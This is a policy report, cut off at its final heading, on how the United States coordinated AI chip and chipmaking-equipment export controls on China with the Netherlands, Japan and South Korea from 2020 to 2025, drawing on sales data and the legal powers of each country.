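# Coordinating AI chip export controls among the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

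## Why US chip controls depend on other countries: the argument up to October 2022

Export controls require companies to get government permission before selling certain goods abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. American firms design most of the world's AI chips, but a Dutch company builds the most precise chipmaking machines, Japanese companies build many of the others, and South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory chips) that AI processors need. Researchers in Washington have therefore argued for years that some restricted goods will still reach China unless allied governments adopt matching controls.

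The machines matter because they limit how many AI chips China can make for itself. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, says in *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* that China is on course to make only 1 to 2 percent as many AI chips in 2026 as US companies do.

### How chips are made, and who makes the machines

A chip starts as part of a silicon disc called a wafer. A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer, repeating a cycle that *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) describes. A deposition machine lays down a thin film, and another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then shines light through a patterned plate, and the light dissolves parts of the photoresist. Etching machines carve the resulting pattern into the film. Other machines clean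 and flatten the surface, and the cycle repeats, dozens of times for some chips. Inspection machines check for errors throughout. This equipment accounts for 70 to 80 percent of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, according to IAPS.

Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are among the largest suppliers of fab machines. The first two are strong in deposition and etching, and KLA is strong in inspection. Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with the first two in deposition and leads in the machines that apply and develop photoresist. In 2019 American firms held 44 percent of the market for fab machines, Japanese firms 29 percent, European firms 23 percent and Chinese firms 1 percent.

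American firms are nearly absent from lithography. The shorter the wavelength of the light, the finer the pattern a machine can print, and the industry labels each generation of chips by a "node", a number of nanometres (nm) that shrinks as the technology advances. Khan and colleagues listed these grades of machine in 2021, when 5 nm was the newest node in production:

| Lithography | Wavelength | Finest node | Main makers |
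|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 nm | 5 nm | ASML (Netherlands) |
| ArF immersion | 193 nm | 7 nm | ASML, Nikon (Japan) |
| ArF dry | 193 nm | 65 nm | ASML, Nikon |
| KrF | 248 nm | 150 nm | ASML, Canon (Japan), Nikon |
| i-line | 365 nm | 350 nm | Canon, ASML, Nikon |

The two ArF types and KrF together make up deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older family. An immersion machine uses the same light as a dry one but puts a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. A fab can print even finer features by exposing one layer several times. This technique, called multiple patterning, is slow and spoils more chips, but it lets an immersion machine do some of the work of an EUV machine.

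### Licences, the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US controls. It keeps a list of goods that exporters need a licence to send to certain countries. Officials typically approve applications that they review case by case (Khan 2021, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*), but almost always refuse those subject to a "presumption of denial".

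The Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies, and anyone who sells them goods under US jurisdiction needs a licence. Sales can continue after a listing. BIS put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the list in 2020 but kept granting licences for sales to it, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025).

The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Where BIS applies it, a Japanese manufacturer that used American machines, software or chips to build a machine in Japan may need an American licence to ship it to China.

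### The leakage argument

The argument for allied cooperation starts from the fact that the United States does not control every chokepoint, meaning a product that few suppliers make and that a buyer cannot soon replace. Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, writing for Brookings (2020), estimated that American, Dutch and Japanese firms together held more than 90 percent of the equipment market. The American share of lithography equipment was close to zero. Khan and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) called EUV and ArF immersion scanners "China's top chokepoint". They reasoned that these are the only machines that combine fine detail with the speed mass production needs, and that they are the most expensive tools in a fab and demand the greatest precision. An EUV scanner has about 100,000 parts.

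That fact alone does not show that Washington needs other countries' help. A fab needs every step in the cycle, so a country that controls the supply of one irreplaceable machine can stop production. In 2022, American firms were the only or dominant suppliers of several kinds of machine, and nearly every Chinese fab used their machines. If no one else could supply substitutes, an American embargo would be enough on its own.

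So the argument depends on the next premise, that foreign firms could sell China what American firms no longer may. This is called backfilling, and it had happened before. When China launched a chip programme called Project 909 in the 1990s, Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold it sensitive equipment while US officials were still discussing American firms' licence applications. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, describes this in *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, published in late 2022 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In 2002 the US Government Accountability Office judged American restrictions on equipment sales to China ineffective, largely because European and Japanese firms kept selling machines less than two generations behind the most advanced.

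These precedents are good evidence about machines that foreign firms already make, but weaker evidence about machines that only American firms make, because a competitor would first have to develop one. The argument therefore also has to assume that foreign replacements would arrive soon enough to undermine the policy. If they would take twenty years, the United States could reasonably act alone.

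If this argument holds, allied governments must restrict their own firms unless Washington can do it for them. Washington could try to do so through the foreign direct product rule. *Preserving the Chokepoints* (CSET, 2022) concluded that such rules can work in the short run but give foreign manufacturers a reason to remove American technology from their products, a response known as design-out. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, had already told investors in October 2020 that the company was looking at non-American alternatives for some measuring tools. Ordinary American controls also typically do not stop US firms from shipping to China from factories abroad, and Applied Materials does half its manufacturing in Singapore.

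In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress had already stated that coordinated controls are generally more effective in the long term, as CNAS (2023) noted. But Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics argued in a commentary, Chorzempa (2020), that other countries were unlikely to help hold back China's technological development in general. He argued that controls work best against well-defined security threats that other suppliers also perceive.

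### Three versions of the recommendation

Three Washington institutions made the case for working with allies between December 2020 and March 2021, and they wanted rather different things.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, was the most doubtful about export controls themselves. In *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020), it argued that the US "rarely has the clout to act unilaterally and be fully effective" because its share of world research spending had fallen from 69 percent in 1960 to 28 percent in 2018. Most of the paper concerns the damage that controls do to American firms, including lost sales and foreign customers redesigning their products to avoid American parts. CNAS wanted governments to use controls only where the target had no other way to get the technology. It did not propose a list of machines to restrict.

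Khan drew one up for CSET a month later. The simplest option covered only lithography. It needed just two partners, the Netherlands and Japan, and a fab that cannot buy lithography machines for a given node has little reason to buy the rest of the production line. If the Dutch refused, the United States and Japan could instead lead controls on other machines, such as atomic layer etching tools, which Britain also supplies. The fullest option covered every equipment chokepoint. Khan favoured it partly because China could concentrate its subsidies on lithography if that were the only thing it lacked, and partly because the United States would show "skin in the game" by restricting its own products, making it easier to ask the Dutch and Japanese to restrict theirs.

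Khan argued that the producing countries should impose controls only if they all acted together, and only on items China could not make. The existing forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had 42 members including Russia and worked by consensus, so Khan proposed a smaller one for the chip-producing democracies. Khan also wanted China to keep buying foreign chips for civilian use, because its dependence on imports would let the suppliers cut off dangerous users later.

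The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created, took up the lithography proposal in its *Blueprint for Action* (2021). It advised the State and Commerce Departments to seek a common policy with the Netherlands and Japan of presumptively denying licences for EUV and ArF immersion machines. The goal was to stay two generations ahead of China in chips. The Commission gave more weight than the think tanks had to two practical obstacles: many allies had no legal power to impose controls on their own, and controls on widely available products are only as strong as the "weakest link". It also suggested that new chip factories in America could give allied toolmakers customers to replace the Chinese ones.

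The Commission's endnotes cite Khan for what each type of lithography machine can do, so the two did not reach their shared judgment about the technology independently. That judgment has still held up well. In June 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* judged that denying China EUV machines had succeeded and that the critical gap in the controls was immersion machines, which Khan and the Commission had both wanted to restrict.

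### The rules of 7 October 2022

The Dutch government had already cooperated once, in 2019, when it declined under American pressure to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China. In May 2022, Deputy Commerce Secretary Don Graves lobbied Dutch officials to stop ASML selling immersion machines there too, The Diplomat (2022) reported, and Washington was also pressing Japan over Nikon and Canon.

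In October 2022 the United States went ahead without its allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) placed new restrictions on advanced chips, computers that contain them, chipmaking equipment, and transactions that support Chinese supercomputers and advanced fabs. The equipment restrictions took effect the same day. Five days later BIS restricted Americans' work in support of certain Chinese fabs.

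The rules define an advanced fab by what it makes. In the summary that Gregory Allen and Emily Benson gave in early 2023, in CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, the thresholds are:

- logic chips, which do the calculating, at 16 nm or below;
- DRAM, or short-term memory, at 18 nm or below;
- NAND, or long-term storage, with 128 layers or more.

BIS then identified eleven types of machine that fabs use only for chips beyond these thresholds and that, CSIS reported, had no foreign substitute. Chinese-owned companies could no longer expect a licence for any of them. The rules for a much longer list of machines, which can make both old and new chips, depended on what the fab produced. SMIC's 14 nm plants faced a presumption of denial for both groups of machines, while its 28 nm plants could still buy the general-purpose machines but not the eleven advanced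 types. Foreign-owned fabs in China faced less strict rules, and BIS soon gave Taiwanese and South Korean companies one-year authorisations to keep equipping theirs.

The policy only partly followed Khan's advice. The United States acted alone, which Khan had warned against, and restricted chips as well as chipmaking machines. But it chose machines that had no foreign substitutes, in line with Khan's reasoning about where controls can work. It also left a lot of room for diplomacy, because BIS wrote new versions of the foreign direct product rule for chips and supercomputers but did not extend the rule to foreign-made chipmaking equipment until December 2024.

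CSIS gave two reasons why the United States moved first. The first was that Chinese chip companies were buying equipment as fast as they could in anticipation of controls, so every month of negotiation gave them time to buy more. The second was that Washington wanted to prove it would not ask allies to bear costs it refused to bear itself, which applied Khan's idea of "skin in the game". Shares in Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA fell more than 18 percent after the announcement, and Applied Materials cut its sales forecast for the quarter by about $400 million.

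GZERO Media (2023) added the less flattering reason that Washington was not sure the other countries would agree. That fits the months of lobbying beforehand and makes the decision look riskier. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo expected an allied agreement within nine months. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to join in January 2023.

### Decades, or a year or two

CSIS gave the starkest estimate of what Washington stood to lose if the Netherlands and Japan had refused to cooperate. On its own, China would probably have needed decades to replace the equipment that American firms could no longer sell, but with Dutch or Japanese help it could have been "back up and running in as little as a year or two."

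Allen and Benson gave no calculation for either figure. They based "decades" on American dominance in several categories and on how far China's small equipment industry lagged behind. They based "a year or two" on the skills of Dutch and Japanese firms in closely related work, and on how an embargo would change those firms' incentives. The firms had stayed out of the niches that Americans dominated because entry would cost billions or tens of billions of dollars in research and win them only a small, unprofitable share. An American embargo would remove their American competitors from the Chinese market. A Japanese company might then find the investment worthwhile, and once established in China it could challenge American firms elsewhere.

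The incentive is plausible, but it may be small. Khan had projected that China would spend only about $1.1 billion in 2021 on equipment for chips at 16 nm and below, compared with $7.5 billion for chips at 28 nm and below. A share of $1.1 billion a year is small next to development costs in the billions, although the market was growing and any sales outside China would add to revenue. It is also unclear how a company could develop a complex new machine in a year or two. Khan noted that getting from a working prototype to a machine fit for mass production can take years.

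The short estimate is most plausible where a foreign firm already sold a similar tool. Wennink said ASML's Chinese customers could turn to Japanese suppliers for deposition tools and to Dutch and Japanese suppliers for measuring tools. Market data support his point for some machines, though as ASML's chief executive he had an interest in saying that American controls would fail. Two Japanese firms, Kokusai and Tokyo Electron, held 84 percent of the market for tube-based deposition and diffusion tools, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. Three American firms held 90 percent of the market for rapid thermal processing tools, which heat a wafer very quickly to change its properties. China could have replaced an American supplier of tube-based tools much sooner than an American supplier of rapid thermal processing tools.

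"Decades" also doesn't apply equally to every type of machine. Khan thought China's best prospects were outside lithography, in the types of machine where American firms were strongest, and expected controls on those machines to remain effective for less time than controls on lithography. Khan and colleagues found that Chinese companies were already selling some deposition tools, one of them reportedly for 5 nm production.

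Both ends of the estimate are therefore best read as extremes, but the case for allied cooperation does not depend on them. If foreign firms would have taken five years and China alone fifteen, an embargo without allies would still have lost most of its effect. Cooperation would have been less urgent, though, because Washington would have had longer to negotiate before foreign firms weakened the embargo.

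### Would China replace the machines anyway?

Even if every ally joins, cutting China off gives it a stronger reason to build its own chipmaking machines. In 2020, CNAS listed this among the drawbacks of controls. China also had plenty of subsidy money to redirect. Before the controls, only 8 percent of an initial $12.7 billion in chip subsidies had gone to equipment and materials, according to Khan. In November 2024, CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argued that the controls risked accelerating China's relative gains, while toolmakers in third countries used America's unilateral controls to win Chinese customers.

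The usual reply is that China had decided on self-sufficiency long before. Allen argues this in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. CNAS researchers also argue it in *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), and they were less worried than their colleagues had been five years earlier. The reply is incomplete, because a country can want something for a decade and still try much harder once it has no choice.

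The better answer is that the work has proved difficult, at least in lithography. ASML needed 17 years and €6 billion to bring EUV to market. In 2021 Khan estimated that China was at least a decade from a commercial EUV machine and might never build one. A Chinese prototype reportedly existed by December 2025, but CNAS estimated that commercial use would begin no earlier than 2030, close to Khan's date. The objection has more force for other machines, because China started from a stronger position.

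Allied participation in the controls can both help and hurt Chinese toolmakers. It closes off the Japanese or Dutch alternative, so Chinese fabs have more reason to buy Chinese tools despite their faults. It can also deprive Chinese toolmakers of parts they cannot yet make, which is why Khan wanted the United States and Germany to control exports of the light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers used in EUV scanners. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's leading lithography company, had reportedly built a machine for 90 nm chips by 2021, but no Chinese fab was yet using it for mass production.

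## The January 2023 agreement and its results to 2024

### The talks

The Dutch government began preparing parliament for new controls about two months before the agreement. On 1 December 2022 ministers sent members a framework for deciding which chip technology to restrict, and a week later officials gave them a confidential briefing. On 12 December the newspaper Financieele Dagblad reported that a deal to limit exports to China already existed. Members asked whether that was true. In answers published by the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2022), the ministers said they could not discuss confidential talks with partner countries.

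That same month BIS put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment on the Entity List, which made it harder for the company to buy foreign parts. CSIS thought this probably helped win over the Dutch and Japanese, whose lithography companies had the most to fear from a Chinese replacement. On 17 January President Biden received the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, at the White House and pressed for tighter limits, according to PBS's *Biden hosts Netherlands prime minister for talks on semiconductors, Ukraine* (2023). Dawn's *US secures deal to limit chip exports to China* (2023) reported that Dutch and Japanese officials reached an agreement ten days later at talks in Washington led by the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. The Netherlands would stop ASML from selling China at least some immersion machines, and Japan would put similar limits on Nikon.

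None of the three governments published a text. Rutte had warned earlier that day that any result might not be very visible, because "we only communicate in a very limited way" on this subject (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). Allen and Benson of CSIS attributed the silence to fear of retaliation, since China had used trade restrictions to punish other countries before. Some officials told them that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because the governments still had details to settle. Each government then had to turn the understanding into its own law, and outsiders had no published text to check the result against.

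Allen and Benson worked out the agreement's likely contents from the products each country makes, the American rules of October 2022 and the powers the Dutch government already had. They inferred that Washington wanted to stop Dutch and Japanese companies from supplying what American firms could no longer sell, and to keep advanced lithography out of China. People who knew the deal confirmed to CSIS that it covered both.

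ArF immersion was the likely boundary for the new lithography restrictions, though this was a well-founded guess. The Dutch had refused to let EUV machines go to China since 2019, so a new deal had to cover less advanced machines. Restricting the oldest DUV machines would have hit factories that make ordinary chips, which Washington said it did not want to stop.

### What the Dutch and Japanese governments did

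In a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced controls on the most advanced immersion lithography and on some deposition equipment (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, 2023). She described the selection as "surgical", meant to avoid needless disruption to supply chains. She would have preferred to act through the Wassenaar Arrangement but expected Russia to block any proposal there, so the Netherlands would draw up a national list in parallel.

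The day after the Dutch letter, Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said his government had not yet made a decision and would consider measures "in light of developments in the Netherlands", LexBlog reported.

The Dutch regulation appeared on 30 June and took effect on 1 September 2023. It requires a licence to export the listed equipment outside the European Union, and its technical annex shows how the government caught immersion machines that the international list had missed. Both lists use a formula for the smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure:

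smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and K is a constant representing how well the rest of the process performs. Both lists cover machines that score 45 nm or less. The international list sets K at 0.35, so an immersion machine with a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35 scores 50 nm and is not covered. The Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) sets K at 0.25, which lowers the same machine's score to 36 nm and brings it under control. A dry machine with an aperture of 0.93 scores 52 nm and is still not covered.

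The regulation then narrows its scope with a second test, overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with one it has already printed. Multiple patterning depends on good overlay. Only machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or better needed a licence, which in practice meant ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors. The list also covers certain deposition tools, the thin membranes that protect the patterned plate in an EUV machine, and specially designed parts, software and technical knowledge for the listed equipment. The ministry expected 24 licence applications at the start and 20 a year after that.

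A year later the government extended its controls to older ASML machines. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), published on 6 September and in force the next day, added immersion machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm, namely the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) says that officials would judge each application separately and that the measure was "not an export ban".

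Japan's trade ministry announced its own list on 31 March 2023 and brought it into force on 23 July. It covers 23 types of equipment: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The Japanese list is much broader than the Dutch one because Japanese firms make many more kinds of machine, and its deposition and etching entries are directly relevant to backfilling.

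Neither country's rules name China. Japan requires licences for all destinations but makes them easier to get for 42 countries and territories, excluding China. When a Dutch member of parliament asked why the March letter had left China out, Schreinemacher answered that Dutch export policy is "country-neutral". The same reply (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel*, 2023) lists the country of destination among the factors officials weigh.

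China reacted despite the neutral wording. By 20 March, the Financieele Dagblad was reporting that China had warned the Dutch cabinet. In the summer, China put export controls on gallium and germanium, two minerals used in chipmaking. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) noted that observers saw a possible link to the Dutch measures.

A licence requirement also does not specify how often officials will refuse. CSIS pointed out that the Dutch could move from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without publishing the change. Sales figures are therefore better evidence of Dutch policy than the regulation. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which obtained data from the five largest toolmakers, found that Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero in 2024.

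### How much the delay cost

Critics have complained that Washington imposed its controls before persuading allies to support them. The Diplomat's *Why US Semiconductor Export Controls Backfire* (2024) described a months-long struggle to win that support. According to WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*, trade lawyer Clete Willems told Congress in February 2023 that the October rules should have been better coordinated, since Dutch and Japanese companies had at first said the rules might help their business in China.

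The delay is easy to measure.

| Step | Date | Days after 7 October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in Washington | 27 January 2023 | 112 |
| Dutch letter to parliament | 8 March 2023 | 152 |
| Japanese rules in force | 23 July 2023 | 289 |
| Dutch rules in force | 1 September 2023 | 329 |
| Dutch extension in force | 7 September 2024 | 701 |

Raimondo had allowed nine months for an agreement, and it took less than four. The rules took longer, another 177 days in Japan and 217 in the Netherlands. The Dutch government gave companies 63 days to adapt between publishing its first regulation and enforcing it, and buyers could use that time too. It gave one day for the 2024 extension.

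Japanese exports give a rough ceiling on what China could buy because of the 289-day delay. Reinsch and colleagues at CSIS report that Japan sent China $3.32 billion of chipmaking equipment and related tools in the first quarter of 2024, 82 percent more than a year before. That puts exports in the first quarter of 2023, which fell within the delay, at about $1.8 billion, or $20 million a day. At that rate, China could have bought just under $6 billion of Japanese equipment over the 289 days. The delay's actual effect was smaller, probably much smaller, because most of those machines never needed a licence under the new rules.

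The later figure is more informative because Japan's controls had been in force for months by early 2024, yet exports to China were far higher than before. The limits of the control list, rather than delay, can explain that increase.

ASML's sales follow the same pattern. China took 26 percent of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2022, 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Delay allowed some of the 2023 sales, because Chinese fabs could keep buying ASML's best immersion models until the Dutch restrictions took effect late that year. Those models can make 5 nm chips, though probably with many defects. But the biggest jump came after the restrictions. Chinese buyers could no longer get the newest models, and they nearly tripled their orders for the NXT:1980i between 2023 and 2024. That machine can make 7 nm chips, and the Dutch did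 not require a licence for it until September 2024. The relevant delay for the NXT:1980i was 701 days, mostly because the first regulation did not cover it.

Chinese buyers were also stocking up. China accounted for 45 percent of the major Western toolmakers' revenue in the first quarter of 2024, almost double its share a year earlier. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and of ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought, which Allen takes to mean that many machines were still waiting to be installed. China's share of ASML's revenue later fell, from 36 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in the first quarter of 2025, as would be expected if customers had merely brought purchases forward.

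### What still reached China, and how

The five toolmakers earned $38 billion from China in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. China accounted for as much as 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue and 36 percent of Applied Materials', according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). The House committee relied on figures the companies supplied and assumed they were accurate. It did not look for illegal sales or accuse any company of making them.

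Most of this trade was lawful because the controls covered few machines. Chinese fabs could still buy equipment for older chips, and they could buy general-purpose tools unless the fab itself was restricted.

The committee's most useful figures cover sales to customers that were already on a US government restriction list at the time of the sale. Not every such sale needs a licence, since one of the three lists the committee used deals only with investment and another identifies companies linked to the Chinese military. In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold these customers $786 million of equipment, 56 percent less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion, together more than three times the two companies' 2022 total.

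Backfilling can explain only part of the foreign firms' gains. American firms' annual sales fell 56 percent to $786 million, a loss of about $1 billion, while ASML and Tokyo Electron gained at least $2.8 billion. Most of ASML's business is lithography, where it has no American competitor, so its sales undermined the restrictions on the customers but took little from American firms. Tokyo Electron does compete with American firms, so any substitution would show up mainly in its $1.23 billion, but the committee's totals do not separate out the sales an American company would otherwise have won.

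American firms found lawful customers too. Lam Research's sales to companies that Washington had already listed fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to companies that Washington listed later, by February 2025, rose by about $2 billion. The committee suspected that the new customers were standing in for the old ones. These sales were possible because the United States restricted one company at a time, so Dutch or Japanese rules would not have prevented them.

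Servicing matters as much as new machines because chip tools need constant repair. ASML runs a repair centre in Beijing. In 2023 and 2024 it applied for US licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers in Huawei's network. BIS had approved none of the applications the committee reviewed. But ASML needs a US licence only for items under US jurisdiction, and it could ship most items from the Netherlands without one. The Dutch rules cover parts specially designed for listed machines, so they did not cover such parts for the NXT:1980i until the 2024 extension.

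Evasion is a separate problem, and nobody has a good estimate of its size. Reinsch and colleagues describe Chinese companies buying controlled goods through foreign shell companies or through domestic traders that face no restrictions. A fab can also misstate what it makes. The same etching tool can serve several generations of chip, so a supplier may not know that a machine it sold for 28 nm production has gone to a 7 nm line. Schreinemacher thought rerouting unlikely for the most advanced Dutch machines, because they are too large and complex to move easily and Dutch staff have to set them up. That reasoning is fair for lithography scanners but weaker for smaller tools. It also does not cover machines that China bought lawfully and then improved, which the American Enterprise Institute says happened with ASML's immersion machines.

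Despite these gaps, the House committee credited the American, Dutch and Japanese controls with some success. China's capacity to make advanced logic chips grew little after 2022, while its share of the market for older chips kept rising. In testimony to Congress, Christopher McGuire similarly concluded that the controls had slowed China, but not enough (McGuire, 2025).

### The design-out dispute

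In late 2024 two programmes at CSIS published opposing accounts of the controls' effect on the equipment industry. William Reinsch, Jack Whitney and Matthew Schleich argued that Chinese fabs were replacing American tools with Chinese ones where possible, and otherwise with tools from Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea or other countries. Gregory Allen answered that China had set out to do this long before the controls and that the sales figures showed no sudden change. The American toolmakers Applied Materials and Onto Innovation funded the first paper, and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, funded the second.

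Reinsch and colleagues have plenty of evidence that Chinese buyers shifted toward domestic equipment in 2023. Chinese toolmakers won 47 percent of the equipment tenders that Chinese foundries issued between January and August. The two largest toolmakers, Naura and AMEC, increased their revenue that year by about half and about a third, respectively. In August AMEC's chief executive announced a plan to replace foreign tools with domestic ones. An investor in the memory maker YMTC told the Financial Times that the company preferred Chinese equipment, then equipment from any country but the United States, and failing that, new equipment developed jointly with a supplier.

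The evidence that allied firms gained at America's expense is thinner, as the paper acknowledges. It cites several American toolmakers who said they had quickly lost business to foreign rivals, and one person who described a Japanese company that was removing American parts and advertising the fact. These sources have a stake in the issue, but a New York Federal Reserve study from April 2024 is consistent with their accounts. It found that non-American firms selling to Chinese companies earned higher revenue and profits after Washington added those customers to its export control lists, while the affected American suppliers lost 8.6 percent of their revenue.

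Allen replies first by citing Chinese planning documents. A government roadmap of September 2015 called for Chinese firms to supply half of the equipment for 90 to 32 nm chips by 2020 and 30 percent for 20 to 14 nm chips by 2025. It also called for Chinese immersion lithography machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The roadmap came more than two and a half years before the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE in April 2018, the event that most alarmed Chinese leaders about their dependence on foreign chips.

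Allen also reports that in 2019 YMTC put more than 800 people, from its own staff and its suppliers', to work on removing American technology. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, so the October 2022 rules did not start the campaign. But the example also lends some support to Reinsch's case, because YMTC acted out of fear of controls, having just seen what they did to ZTE. Allen accepts that controls made China more eager to replace American tools. He argues, however, that eagerness is not enough to build machines, and that the later controls also cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and experts.

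The two papers differ most on how much of its own equipment China makes. Reinsch and colleagues say Chinese firms supplied 21 percent in 2022 and 40 percent in 2023. Allen puts the 2023 figure at 9.6 percent and mentions another estimate of 15 percent.

These figures may measure different things. Reinsch and colleagues define their rate as the share of tools made in China, while Allen counts money spent. If 40 percent of the tools accounted for 9.6 percent of the spending, the average Chinese tool would have cost about a sixth as much as the average imported one. This is plausible because the imports included lithography machines that cost tens of millions of dollars each, while Chinese firms sold mostly simpler equipment. It would mean that Chinese suppliers had won much of the market for simpler equipment but little of the market for more complex equipment. Neither paper makes this comparison,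 and the 40 percent figure may be too high.

Allen's other main piece of evidence is that the three big American toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024. This rules out any collapse in their Chinese business. But it is weak evidence about design-out, because a company can sell more each year while losing share of a market that grows faster still, and because stockpiling inflated sales in the last two years. CSET later found that China gained global market share between 2019 and 2024 in deposition and in etching and cleaning, where American firms are strong, but its data do not record where each sale took place, so they don't show what happened inside Chinese fabs either. Reinsch and colleagues proposed that the Commerce Department survey toolmakers on what share of Chinese tenders they win, which would be a much better measure of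 design-out.

Both papers argue that the allies' rules should match America's more closely, but they differ on how to achieve this. Allen thinks partial controls have nearly all the drawbacks of strict ones and few of the benefits. Reinsch and colleagues want Washington to compromise on memory chips and on 14 and 16 nm logic chips, because allies do not regard these as advanced enough to threaten their security. Talks on a fuller agreement with the Netherlands and Japan had reportedly broken down over memory and older logic chips.

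## Allied law, South Korea and the work of policy researchers

The 2023 agreement produced Dutch and Japanese lists of restricted machines. American rules also restrict particular customers, particular uses and the work of American engineers, and allies' laws have few equivalents to these restrictions. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) compares American powers with those of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China.

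### Four kinds of control

A list-based control covers specified products regardless of who buys them, while an end-user control covers anything a specified buyer orders. An end-use control covers unlisted goods when the buyer will use them for a specified purpose, such as making advanced chips. A services control covers people's work, so an engineer who helps run a Chinese fab may need a licence even if every machine in it is Chinese.

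The table summarises the powers that Allen and Goldston describe. WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction.

| Control | United States | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | Can single out China and cover goods made abroad | Can add items to a national list | Can add items to a national list | Can probably add items agreed with a few partners, since August 2024 |
| End-user | Entity List | None | WMD and some military users | People and bodies under UN sanctions |
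| End-use | Includes making advanced chips in China | WMD, military uses, cyber-surveillance | WMD | WMD |
| Services | Includes helping China make advanced chips | WMD and some military uses | WMD | WMD |

Suppose a Dutch company sells a deposition tool that is on no control list to a Chinese fab making 7 nm chips. An American competitor would need a licence because of what the fab makes, and if the fab were on the Entity List, it would need one whatever the fab made. The Dutch government cannot stop the sale for either reason. It could add the tool to its national control list, but exporters would then need a licence to send it anywhere outside the European Union. These limits help explain ASML's large, lawful sales to customers on American restriction lists.

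The other ways to target a Chinese company are not promising. EU governments can use sanctions, but only if all member states agree. South Korea's list follows the UN Security Council, where China has a veto.

American and allied controls on services differ mainly in how governments interpret similar rules. In October 2022 BIS decided that helping China make advanced chips "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction, which brought such work under an existing American control. Allied governments also control services connected with these weapons, but they don't think those controls cover chipmaking.

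No ally has a working equivalent of the foreign direct product rule either. Japan saw the consequences after July 2019, when it began requiring individual licences to export hydrogen fluoride and some other chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis cited by Allen and Goldston, Japanese companies moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea, where the licensing requirement did not apply.

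The same episode complicates their finding that allies lack country-specific controls. Japan had tightened licensing for one country by removing it from a list of trusted partners. Its 2023 equipment rules also favour a group of countries that excludes China. Japanese officials can therefore treat China differently without naming it.

### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot fill the gap

The Wassenaar Arrangement could give all its members the same control list, but Russia has blocked important controls on emerging technologies, according to the European Commission. Members usually add items only once a year. A new item can take up to three years even in favourable conditions, while the first Dutch national list took less than a year.

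Expelling Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement would not make it sufficient for controlling chip exports to China. Its founding document rules out controls directed "against any state or group of states", so members could not use it to restrict China as a whole. The arrangement has no equivalent of the US Entity List, and its provision for unlisted goods covers only military uses in countries under an arms embargo. Taiwan, which makes over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips, is not a member.

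Some like-minded governments have started to coordinate their national control lists informally, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one". This avoids the Russian veto, but each government still has to put the list into its own law.

### Powers, capacity and will

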